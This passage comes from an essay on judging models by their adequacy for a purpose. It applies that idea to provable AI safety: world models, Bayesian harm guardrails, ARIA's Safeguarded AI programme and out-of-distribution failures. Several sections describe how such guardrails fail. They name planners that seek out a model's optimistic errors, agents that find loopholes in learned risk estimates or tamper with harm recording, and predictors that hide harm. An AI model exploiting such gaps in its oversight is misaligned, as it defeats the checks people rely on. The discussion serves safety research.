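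A false model can still serve its purpose well. Oliver and colleagues mention Newtonian mechanics, which is strictly false but gives valid predictions wherever its errors have no significant effect. It predicts eclipses well, but its figure for the slow turning of Mercury's orbit is off by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Modellers sometimes leave out a process they know to be real, to see how much it contributes.

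### One use and a type of use

Parker defines two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in an instance of use if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate in a type of use if, across all uses of that type, the purpose is very likely to be achieved. Her example is a model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether a storm surge will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. One correct forecast shows that the model was adequate for that storm, but forecasters want to know whether it will nearly always be right when they use it in their usual way.

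In these terms, the safe landing of Artemis II showed that NASA's heat shield analysis was adequate for that flight, but not that it would be adequate for later ones.

The purpose also determines how much error is acceptable. The National Research Council compares two ways of forecasting the next day's maximum temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. Repeating today's maximum gives a forecast that is within 14 degrees Fahrenheit on 90 percent of days. The National Weather Service forecast, which uses computer models and more data, is within 6 degrees equally often. Repeating today's maximum involves no physics, but it is adequate for someone who needs to be within 14 degrees nine times out of ten, though not for someone who needs to be within 6 degrees that often.

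### User, method and circumstances

A model also has to suit the people who use it, the method they follow and the circumstances they work in. Parker gives examples of each kind of mismatch. Very accurate equations can be too complex to explain anything to their users. A forecasting model can fail because a simplification in it amplifies the usual errors in its starting data, though it would work well with a better method of estimating those data. A physical model for teaching can fail because vibrations in the room disturb it.

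A more realistic model isn't always better for the job. Parker describes a model that Dutch researchers built to compare water policies for the Rhine delta through the end of the century. It had to be accurate enough about floods and droughts, but also fast enough to try many policies within a five-year programme. A slower, more detailed model could have been less useful.

### When a good fit is evidence

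A match with past data supports a claim of adequacy only if an adequate model is more likely to produce the match than an inadequate one. In terms of odds,

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | adequate) / P(match | inadequate).

Suppose an adequate surge model would pass a test on past storms 90 percent of the time and an inadequate one 15 percent of the time. Passing multiplies the odds that the model is adequate by 6, which raises an even chance to about 86 percent. Suppose instead that the modellers have tuned the model to those storms, so that an inadequate model would pass 90 percent of the time and an adequate one 95 percent. Passing then raises an even chance only to about 51 percent.

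Parker points out that a model may predict well because all its errors are small, or because large errors offset one another. An evaluator therefore needs a hypothesis about how the model succeeds before she can tell how closely each part should match the data. For example, the baseball model without air resistance was adequate for drops of up to 60 metres because its errors offset one another, but it was not adequate for drops of 100 metres.

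Gramelsberger and colleagues add that the best value of a parameter can depend on the purpose and may not be the true value. This happens when the parameter compensates for errors elsewhere in the model, and those errors matter more for some purposes than for others.

### One climate model and several questions

*Confirmation and Climate Models*, a debate between Lloyd and Parker (2009), describes the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl's comparison of 11 climate models. All of them simulated twentieth-century temperatures well, but they differed by up to a factor of three in how strongly aerosols (fine particles in the air) affected the climate, and by a factor of two in how much the climate responded to a given change.

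A simple calculation shows how this is possible. Let

warming = λ(G − A),

where G is the heating from greenhouse gases, A is the cooling from aerosols (both in watts per square metre) and λ is the warming per unit of net heating. The table compares two invented models that differ by the factors Kiehl found, and it assumes that aerosols stay constant.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosol cooling, A | 0.5 | 1.5 |
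| Response, λ | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Past warming, with G = 2.5 | 0.7 °C | 0.7 °C |
| Future warming, with G = 6 | 1.9 °C | 3.2 °C |

Past warming can't distinguish the models. If the truth is somewhere between them, either is adequate for deciding whether warming will exceed 1.5 °C, but neither is known to be adequate for predicting the amount of warming to within half a degree. Kiehl argued that differences between models will matter less as greenhouse gases come to dominate. This is a fair point about aerosols, but the models' responses would still differ by a factor of two.

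Local rainfall is harder for the same kind of model to predict. The global models of the time divided the atmosphere into boxes 100 to 300 kilometres wide, large enough to contain a whole city, and could only approximate clouds and convection. An error in where the winds carry moisture can move rain from one region to another while barely changing the global average temperature. Official British projections launched in 2009 gave probabilities for local changes such as rainfall in central London in 2080. *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models* argues that crucial assumptions behind these projections are untenable. But it also says that knowing even roughly what is likely may be reason enough to limit climate change.

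Statistical correction of the output probably can't close this gap. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth see little reason to expect that correcting an extrapolated projection would remove errors that all current climate models share.

Climate scientists already judge models by purpose. Some models in a recent generation projected much more warming than earlier research had suggested. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?*, scientists excluded these models or gave them less weight when estimating future warming, but did not do so when estimating some other variables.

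### Objections to Parker's account

If every use of a model needs its own evidence, trust in the model may be too narrow to be useful. In the same exchange, Elisabeth Lloyd defends the view that varied successes confirm the model itself. For example, climate models reproduced changes in the height of the tropopause, the top of the lower atmosphere, although nobody had used those changes to tune the models. Two independent matches of this kind support a model more than either does alone. Gramelsberger and colleagues partly agree, because a broad range of successes makes it more likely that the equations capture the main physical processes, which is evidence for many purposes at once. But a new purpose may depend on a different process or on finer detail, so somebody still has to check whether the old successes are relevant to it.

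The objection is harder to answer when producers don't know who will use their product. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extended the account to scientific data. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) replies with a case from microbiome research, arguing that adequacy can be a poor standard when different people generate and use the data. Producers could publish figures for accuracy in many respects and leave users to judge adequacy. That seems workable, but a producer then can't certify a general-purpose product for uses nobody has yet described.

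Another objection is that the account lets values into science, since someone must choose the purpose and decide how reliable the model must be. Parker accepts that the required probability of success can depend on how important the purpose is. *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment* (Lusk and Elliott, 2022) treats this as an advantage because it gives values a place in assessment. An evacuation planner and an insurer may reasonably want different things from the same surge model, but once each has stated a requirement, whether the model meets it is a question of fact.

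The danger is that someone could choose an easier purpose after seeing the results. Parker recommends a version of this. The philosopher Joel Katzav had objected that scientists often can't tell whether climate models are adequate for precise long-term predictions, and that they should instead assess whether the results are "real possibilities". She replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and one for which the evidence is clearer. This is reasonable as long as the decision changes too, because a planner who learns that a flood is possible can't treat that result as the flood's probability.

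Critics can also say that adequacy is untestable when nobody can observe the outcome. An engineer can't wait for a reactor to leak to find out whether her model of the radioactive plume is adequate. She can test it on other materials released elsewhere, but if those sites are flat and the reactor is surrounded by hills, success gives only weak support. Knutti et al. (2017) describe the same difficulty for climate. Weather forecasters can measure their skill by checking forecasts repeatedly, but there is no agreed way to turn a model's fit to past climate into a measure of its skill at projection. Parker replies that this uncertainty comes from our evidence and is not a fault in her account. I think that's right, since judging models by their truth wouldn't supply the missing observations. Predictive validation can reduce the uncertainty only where engineers have a reliable theory linking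 the tested conditions to the untested ones.

The most serious objection is that truth explains why a model extrapolates. Newton's laws work for untested buildings because they are very nearly true in those conditions, whereas a forecast that repeats today's temperature gives no information about a changed climate. Parker can accept this, because she thinks a model is unlikely to succeed by luck across a wide range of uses, and she allows a purpose to include getting the right answer for roughly the right reasons. A model whose errors cancel may be adequate for a narrow use, but it has to get more of the causes right to stay adequate as the range of uses widens.

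### Showing that no action causes harm

Safety proofs for AI systems need a model for a very wide purpose. To predict one quantity q in known conditions, a model has to satisfy

|predicted q − actual q| ≤ tolerance.

To show that a system is safe, it has to satisfy a condition on every sequence of actions open to that system:

if the model classes the sequence as harmless, it is harmless in reality.

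A system that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 3,000 years. A proof can be much quicker if the problem has structure it can use, but it covers only what the model predicts for each sequence. If the model classes even one harmful sequence as harmless, the model is inadequate for verifying safety.

The system may also be more likely than chance to choose those sequences. Suppose the model wrongly passes one harmful sequence in a million. A system that picked a single sequence at random would rarely pick one of these. But a system that compares a million random sequences has about a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them, and it may choose that one because a dangerous shortcut looks efficient in a model that omits the danger. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*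 (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an established problem in machine learning. Searching for high scores leads planning programs to the places where a model is too optimistic, so better average accuracy doesn't prevent catastrophic failures there. The AI system is in effect the model's user, and a model adequate for a cautious engineer may be inadequate for a program that searches it for the best score.

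Yu and colleagues also distinguish predicting what usually happens from predicting what would happen if someone acted differently. For a history h and future observations o, the first is P(o | h) and the second is P(o | h, do(a)), where do(a) means that someone sets the action a from outside. Years of traffic records could give a very good model of ordinary driving on a mountain road. But if no recorded driver took the bends at twice the usual speed, no data supports the model's prediction for that action. A safety claim has to cover such actions unless something prevents the system from taking them.

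Research on learning from rewards offers a formal picture of how the demand grows. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function v gives each state of the world a score. For a policy π, the Bellman update of v in state s is

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)],

the expected immediate reward r plus the score of the next state s′, discounted by a factor γ. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for chosen sets of policies and value functions, if it gives the same updates for all of them. With small sets, the model can ignore anything irrelevant to the task, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that each addition to the sets can rule out more models. Eventually only the true one is left, provided that it was among the candidates.

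A safety claim is less demanding than this in one respect, because it requires a correct verdict on harm and not an exact score. A model that exaggerates danger can be wrong about almost everything and still be adequate, just as a bridge's weight limit can be adequate while forbidding many lorries that would cross safely. But a model that classed every action as harmful would be useless. The system must be allowed to do something, and the model must be right that each permitted action is safe.

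The difficulty therefore depends heavily on what the system can do. A thermostat can switch a heater on or off, and an engineer can examine both actions. Nobody can list everything that an AI agent could do by writing software and sending messages, and the effects depend on how other people respond. If the agent is given a new tool, the model has to serve a wider purpose, so a model that was adequate before may no longer be. Even if the actions could be listed, small doubts about each would add up. If an assessor is 99.9 percent sure of the model for each of 100 kinds of action, her confidence c in all of them together could be as low as 90 percent. The bound on the probability of harm would then be about 10 percent, even if the p in the proof were tiny.

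## What guaranteed-safe AI asks of a world model

A proof that an AI agent is safe needs a world model that is right even about actions no one has examined. Dalrymple and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a guaranteed-safe system. The definition also requires a guarantee from a verifier and a specification of the risks society accepts, ideally set after public deliberation. The world model must cover all future effects of the system and its surroundings that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate them, which means allowing for more outcomes than can really happen.

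### What the model may leave out

The definition doesn't require a complete model of the world. The detail a model needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the system, much as adequacy in Parker's account depends on the purpose. A model for proving that a delivery robot never hits anyone can leave out what is in the parcels.

The model can also be crude if it errs in the safe direction, as a bridge's weight limit does. Suppose an AI system controls the flow into a water tank, and the model records the level only as low, normal or overflowing. The real tank can overflow within an hour from near the top of the normal band. So a conservative model must allow an overflow within an hour from any normal level, because it doesn't distinguish the top of the band from the bottom. Computer scientists call this a sound abstraction, since the model allows everything the real tank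 can do. If a proof rules out overflow in the model, the real tank won't overflow either. But the controller has to keep the tank low, even though a half-full tank would be safe.

Someone still has to decide which effects are relevant. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge modelled the wind forces they thought mattered, and they would not have learned about flutter from a definition that required them to include every relevant force.

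### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give if it worked.

| Level | World model | How people could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with the assumptions left implicit in the training data and design | There is nothing explicit to check |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Compare its outputs with observations |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models | See whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed |
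| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning | Have human specialists audit them fully |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena | Prove that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | No model needs checking |

Level 5 suits claims about a program's inputs and outputs, such as that it always returns a list in alphabetical order. It is much less useful for claims about harm, because whether an output harms someone depends on the world in which it is used. A single system can also mix levels, using a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

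Engineers can write a world model by hand where they know or control the environment, as they have for aircraft controllers. This may be impossible for an economy or an ecosystem, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the model as a program that people can read, or learning a probability distribution over many models from data. Their most ambitious proposal is to derive the model from physics. They argue that current theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that the specification can forbid the system from leaving those domains. But they acknowledge that this would take an immense amount of computation, and that physics alone isn't enough to determine, for example, whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

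Few of these checks are validation in the engineering sense. Auditing a model relies on expert judgement, and comparing a learned model with published ones shows whether the models agree. Learning from data is closer to calibration. All are useful, but none supplies the error rate ε that the paper's formula requires. Dalrymple and colleagues do say that the model should represent its own uncertainty and the domain where it applies, which assumes that someone can determine both.

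For human behaviour, they propose that the model give a set of things each person might do, without probabilities, rather than a precise prediction. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for all of them. Suppose a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second and a robot needs two seconds to stop. The robot must then begin braking while every pedestrian is still at least 6 metres from its stopping point. This is a sensible way to handle ignorance, but a robot on a crowded pavement might never be able to move. The set is also much harder to specify for a system that acts by sending messages, because a message can lead people to do a very wide range of things.

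### A bound on harm across many theories

A guarantee can also take a weaker form, an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm that becomes accurate with enough computation. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies limits of this kind that don't require choosing a single world model. Yoshua Bengio also co-authored the guaranteed-safe framework.

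They start from a list of theories. Each theory is a world model that gives the probability of every observation, and the probability that a given action causes harm. Each also has a prior probability, which the system updates as data arrive:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory).

Before every action, a guardrail finds the highest probability of harm under any theory that remains plausible, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

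The simplest result applies when the observations are independent draws from one distribution. If the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and no two theories make identical predictions, the true theory eventually becomes the most probable and stays so. The guardrail can then choose the theory with the largest value of

P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action).

Once the true theory is the most probable, the chosen theory can't predict less harm than the true one, because a less probable theory is chosen only if it predicts more harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory eventually becomes the most probable, but they give no general figure for how much data this takes.

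An agent that learns also changes its behaviour, so its observations are usually not independent draws. For this case they rank the theories from most to least probable and keep theory n if

P(n | data) ≥ α × [P(1 | data) + … + P(n | data)],

where α is a small number chosen in advance. If

α < δ × P(true theory),

with P(true theory) meaning its prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory, action) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory, action) among the theories kept.

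This holds at all times and for every action at once. The proof uses the quantity 1/P(true theory | data), which does not rise on average when the true theory generates the data. A positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. So the probability of the true theory has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior, and while it stays above that level, the guardrail does not discard the true theory.

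The condition on α makes sense only if the true theory has a prior above zero. This is realisability, the assumption that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses considered.

### When the true theory is missing

Suppose an AI controller could run a pump at a high speed that nobody has tried. The pump sometimes vibrates at normal speed, and there are three possible explanations.

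| Theory | Days with vibration at normal speed | Chance that high speed wrecks the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 10% | 1% |
| Loose mounting | 30% | 3% |
| Resonance in the pipes | 20% | 60% |

In this example, resonance is the true theory, and the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5 percent chance of harm. All three theories are on the list with equal priors and δ is 5 percent, so α has to be below about 0.017, and we set it to 0.01. After the pump vibrates on 20 of the first 100 days, the probability of resonance is about 92 percent, that of a loose mounting 7 percent and that of a worn bearing 1 percent. The guardrail keeps all three theories, calculates a 60 percent chance of harm and blocks the action.

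Now suppose nobody thought of resonance. With the same data, the probability of a loose mounting is 87 percent and that of a worn bearing is 13 percent. The highest chance of harm under either theory is 3 percent, so the guardrail allows the action, which has a 60 percent chance of wrecking the pump. More data don't help. If the pump vibrates on 200 of 1,000 days, the probability of a loose mounting rises above 99.9999 percent, because both theories are wrong but that one fits the data better. The guarantee no longer applies, but nothing in the guardrail's calculation shows this.

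The posterior can also keep swinging between wrong theories instead of settling on one. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the real coin is fair, but the two candidate theories are that it is biased towards heads and that it is equally biased towards tails. If each biased coin lands on its favoured side 60 percent of the time, each extra head multiplies the odds on the heads-biased theory by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for one side is typical, which would put the odds above 10¹⁷ to one in favour of a false theory. Later the odds swing just as far the other way, and this continues forever.

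An engineer could catch both mistakes by comparing the favoured theory with the data. A loose mounting should have caused about 300 days of vibration in 1,000, give or take 14, but there were only 200. If the resonance shook the pump on 30 percent of days, as a loose mounting would, no record from normal speed could reveal the missing theory. Dropping light loads likewise couldn't reveal a rail that binds only under heavy ones.

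This version also shows the method's main strength. If somebody had put the 30 percent resonance on the list, the data would never have favoured it over a loose mounting or counted against it. The guardrail would have kept it and blocked the action until someone tested the pump. An ordinary best-fitting model might have dropped it on the first day. The method depends on somebody, or some program, having proposed the right theory.

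Predicting harm raises the same problem. One theory might predict when harm happens, and another when the monitoring system records harm. They agree on all the data until the recording fails or someone tampers with it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the guardrail should keep both theories, so that the AI system can avoid even a first attempt at tampering if the true theory counts it as harm.

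### The price of caution

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game. An agent chose among 10 options for up to 25 turns, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too large. The rewards could depend on the options' features in 1,024 ways, all equally likely at the start, so for a δ of 5 percent the theorem needs α below about 0.00005.

With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With larger values, it usually underestimated the danger of an action that had a 50 percent chance of exploding. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the probability of harm over all the theories. The true theory was always among the 1,024, so the game measures how cautious the bound is but doesn't test realisability.

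Averaging is less cautious about dangerous theories with low priors. Suppose the 30 percent resonance has a prior of only 1 percent, and the other two theories share the rest equally. Once the data exclude a worn bearing, resonance has a probability of about 2 percent and the average chance of harm is 4.1 percent, below the threshold. A guardrail that took the most pessimistic plausible theory, with α set below 0.0005 as the theorem requires, would still give a 60 percent chance of harm.

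Bengio and colleagues list open problems, including how to limit this overcaution, how to compute the probabilities at all, and how to prevent an agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimate of risk. They also hope to work with partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, which could remove the need for any one candidate theory to be right about everything.

### Later versions of the Bayesian approach

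*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and that could act as a guardrail for other AI systems. It describes a further difficulty with unfamiliar situations. The probability of harm in a scenario X is

P(harm | X) = P(harm and X) / P(X),

which is undefined if the model gives X a probability of zero. The suggested remedy is to reject any query whose premise falls below a small probability, especially if harm could result. This seems right, because a situation the model considers nearly impossible is probably one where its predictions have little support. It could also rule out many new and useful actions.

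Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the idea much further and state realisability as an explicit requirement. They defend it by using an enormous list of theories, which includes any causal model that someone could write in natural language, mathematics or computer code of any length. By the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted claim that a program can carry out any step-by-step procedure, this list should cover every known scientific model.

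This defence makes it much more likely that the list includes the true theory, but that theory may still have too little weight to be useful. The prior falls exponentially with a theory's length. If each extra bit halves the prior, a 1,000-bit theory, about as long as a sentence of text, starts with a probability of around 10⁻³⁰¹. Under the 2024 theorem, α would have to be smaller still, and a guardrail that kept every theory of that weight would probably block almost everything. The 2026 design avoids this by comparing an averaged probability of harm with a threshold, but it loses the protection of relying on the most pessimistic theory.

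Its main theorem is about a different danger, that training might produce a predictor which systematically hides harm. In simplified form, it is

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, partly because training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause, but they have not measured either. The theorem also defines danger relative to the posterior, not the real world, and they acknowledge that their theorems don't establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. In the example with no resonance theory, a perfectly honest predictor would report a 3 percent chance of harm.

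### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build this kind of system is by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan for what he called a gatekeeper. Advanced AI models would help specialists write a mathematical world model of the task and a safety specification. The AI models would then search for a proof that a controller, also an AI system, met the specification, and a simple, verified program would check the proof. Teams of people would audit the world model, because the safety guarantee depends on it.

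Dalrymple planned to demonstrate this in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing supply chains. Suitable fields had to be "known in principle", with broad scientific agreement and adequate measurements, and "predictable in principle", so that tiny differences in starting conditions don't make the forecast useless. The difficulty should come from having many interacting parts. These criteria favour fields where engineers already know how to validate a model over the open-ended settings that make general AI agents so hard to model.

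The larger aim was political. Dalrymple thought rival countries and companies might rationally agree to follow the approach if the demonstrations convinced scientists that it could make advanced AI safe within 15 years and still deliver more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

In November 2025 the agency cancelled the next stage of the programme's machine-learning strand, shortly before applications closed. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple gave the speed of AI progress as the reason. Each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that the agency would have chosen no team. The programme would instead build a broader set of tools that any AI system could use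 to write and check proofs. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

Nora Ammann, who had become programme director, confirmed the change in May 2026 in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis. She wrote that £18 million set aside for machine learning had moved to the tools. A second reason she gave for the new direction was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would now concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

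Ammann chose cybersecurity because the need is urgent and the potential unusually strong. She cites an earlier US military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple had mentioned that information technology gives faster feedback. Neither gave as a reason that world models had proved too difficult, so the change is not evidence that they are.

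However, a world model has much less to capture in cybersecurity than in most uses of AI. A programming language has exact rules, so a proof about a program depends far less on uncertain facts about nature or people. The proof still assumes that the processor behaves as modelled and that attackers have no route the model omits. Ammann lists checking software against models of the hardware among the later steps. Electricity grids, clinical trials and epidemics are also still listed as possible applications, but the programme ends in 2027, so it may not produce much evidence about them.

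For fields such as climate, ecology and macroeconomics, Ammann expects that the programme may have to change what it verifies, "from correctness to consistency". A checker could then presumably show that a model doesn't contradict itself or the recorded evidence, but not that the model is true. This would help scientists, and Ammann says that the aim in these fields is not to certify autonomous systems, but it would be a poor basis for a guardrail. In the pump example, a loose mounting and the 30 percent resonance fit every record from normal speed equally well, but the chance of wrecking the pump at high speed is 20 times greater with one than with the other.

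## Learned world models outside their training data

Nobody has equations for most of what an AI agent might affect, so its world model would have to be learned largely from data. The lower levels in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking, such as a trained simulator, are built this way. An engineer has reasons beyond her own tests to trust Newton's laws at an untested height, but a learned model's predictions depend only on its training examples and the tendencies its design gives it. Several research groups have measured how well such models extrapolate by training them on one range of conditions and testing them on another.

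### Video generators and moving balls

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video generators on simple simulations of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball thrown sideways and falling. Each generator received the first three frames of a video, enough to work out the balls' speeds, and produced the rest. The researchers compared the speeds in the generated videos with the true ones.

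Within the trained range of speeds and sizes, the best generator's average error for the constant-speed ball was 0.012. This was nearly perfect, since measuring speeds from the true videos gives an error of 0.010. Outside the range the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large, even though multiplying speed by time gives the right answer at any speed. More data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized generator's error outside the range was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

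The mistakes suggest that the generators were imitating the nearest training example. After training on speeds between 2.5 and 4, a generator made slower balls speed up. When the training videos also included mirror images, slow balls sometimes reversed direction. Another generator was trained only on red balls and blue squares. When given a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square in all 1,400 tests.

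The generators did much better between their examples than beyond them. For collisions, new pairs of speeds inside the convex hull of the training data gave errors almost as small as familiar pairs, while pairs outside it gave large errors. The hull is a useful guide to accuracy here because only two speeds vary. The generators could also combine familiar objects in new ways. Kang and colleagues made scenes from eight kinds of object, four at a time, which allows 70 combinations. People judged 67 percent of the videos of unseen combinations implausible when the generator had trained on six combinations, but only 10 percent when it had trained on 60. This success is useful in practice because a robot in a new kitchen mostly meets familiar objects in new arrangements.

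*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) also reports an encouraging result. It adapted existing video generators to scenes of an object swinging from a moving support, without any training signal that stated a physical law. The adapted generators obeyed a nonlinear law on cases they hadn't seen, although the nonlinear terms accounted for only 0.74 percent of the swing's squared displacement in training. They still failed to produce the swing from a single starting frame, so reproducing a law and working out an object's state from a picture seem to be separate abilities. The success on unseen cases doesn't contradict the failures at unfamiliar speeds, because an unseen case can lie well inside the trained range.

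### Planets without gravity

A model can also predict the quantity it was trained on very accurately and still be useless for predicting a closely related one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

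They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which follows from Newton's law,

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Using 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system as examples, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also searched for the formula that best described its force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five didn't contain the distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

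The comparison is a somewhat unfair test because the force is proportional to the planet's mass, and the positions reveal little about that mass. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun. But a network that had learned gravity should still have found that the force weakens with distance.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Their networks' preferred moves were legal about 90 percent of the time, but the boards the networks reconstructed often had errors that didn't change which moves were legal. The networks had learned little about the board beyond what the training task required. This is a problem for safety proofs because models seldom learn to predict harm itself.

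### Storms stronger than any in the data

The largest tests are in weather forecasting. Physics-based forecasts solve equations for the atmosphere, with embedded models for processes such as clouds. AI weather models instead learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and on average their forecasts are now often more accurate than the physics-based ones.

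Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed the strongest storms from the training data of the AI weather model FourCastNet. Stronger storms have lower air pressure, so they deleted every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly corresponds to cyclones of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained another version with the same number of calmer moments deleted. They trained five copies of each version from different random starting points, then forecast 20 Category 5 storms, running each storm from 51 slightly different initial states.

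The comparison version followed the storms' intensification fairly well. The version trained without strong cyclones barely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals, although pressures in the real storms fell below 970. When the researchers started it from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970, but only because the calculation became unstable.

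These forecasts gave no sign of error. They showed a moderate Category 3 storm, which was plausible, but relying on them to decide whether to evacuate a city would be disastrous. The two versions also scored about the same on everyday weather and weak cyclones, so the usual tests would not have revealed the difference. The data included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but those storms draw their energy from a different process and didn't improve the forecasts.

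Removing strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean had a much milder effect. A version trained without strong storms in the western Pacific still forecast that Pacific storms would intensify, and for 3 of 13 storms it did as well as the version trained on everything. It had apparently learned from Atlantic storms, which work in the same way. So the model could forecast strong storms in a region where it had seen none if it had trained on them elsewhere, but it couldn't extrapolate from Category 1 and 2 storms to Category 5.

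### Record-breaking heat

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested several AI models on every case in 2020 in which a place broke its 1979–2017 record for the month, including 162,751 heat records. They compared the AI forecasts with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Most of the AI models did better than HRES on average weather, but HRES did better on records at almost every forecast length. The AI errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near the old record.

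Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that much of this gap comes from how the models were compared. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which pushes that forecast toward the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 90 percent chance of 35 °C and a 10 percent chance of 45 °C, the best forecast by squared error is 36 °C, so such a model would not forecast 45 °C even if it had the odds exactly right. HRES forecasts one possible outcome, so it will sometimes forecast the extreme.

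Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles (sets of many forecasts) for heat in 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for the best AI ensemble. On a standard score for predicting three days ahead whether a record would occur, that AI ensemble was 24 percent better than the physics-based one, and 10 percent better when they checked both against weather stations. A simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble closed much of the gap.

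The result depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. The two commonly used reconstructions of the weather contained about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records for 2022, and only 317,000 appeared in both. The AI ensembles lost much of their advantage when compared against one of them. The study covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues say they haven't ruled out limits on extrapolation.

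I think both sets of results are compatible with Sun's experiment. A local record is often not new to the model, since a temperature that has never occurred in London can be ordinary in Seville, so success on such records is much like success across oceans. It's also not clear that better ensembles would have helped in Sun's experiment, because its forecasts were already an ensemble and all the realistic ones fell short.

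Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) that, for about 90 percent of the 2025 cyclones they could score, the best AI ensemble located the storm more accurately than the physics-based one, but it still underestimated peak winds. The difference is probably because a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on sudden turns, which are rare.

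### Choosing the action that looks safest

A storm doesn't respond to errors in its forecast, but a planner that searches a model tends to find the places where the model is too optimistic, as Yu and colleagues warned. The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simple case.

Suppose 1,000 actions all do the same harm, h. The model's estimate for action i is

ĥᵢ = h + eᵢ,

where the errors eᵢ are independent and follow a bell curve with average zero and standard deviation s. The model is unbiased, so its estimate for any action chosen in advance is right on average. But the planner chooses the lowest of the 1,000 estimates, and the lowest of 1,000 such errors averages −3.2s.

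| Actions compared | Average understatement of harm for the safest-looking one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5s |
| 100 | 2.5s |
| 1,000 | 3.2s |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9s |

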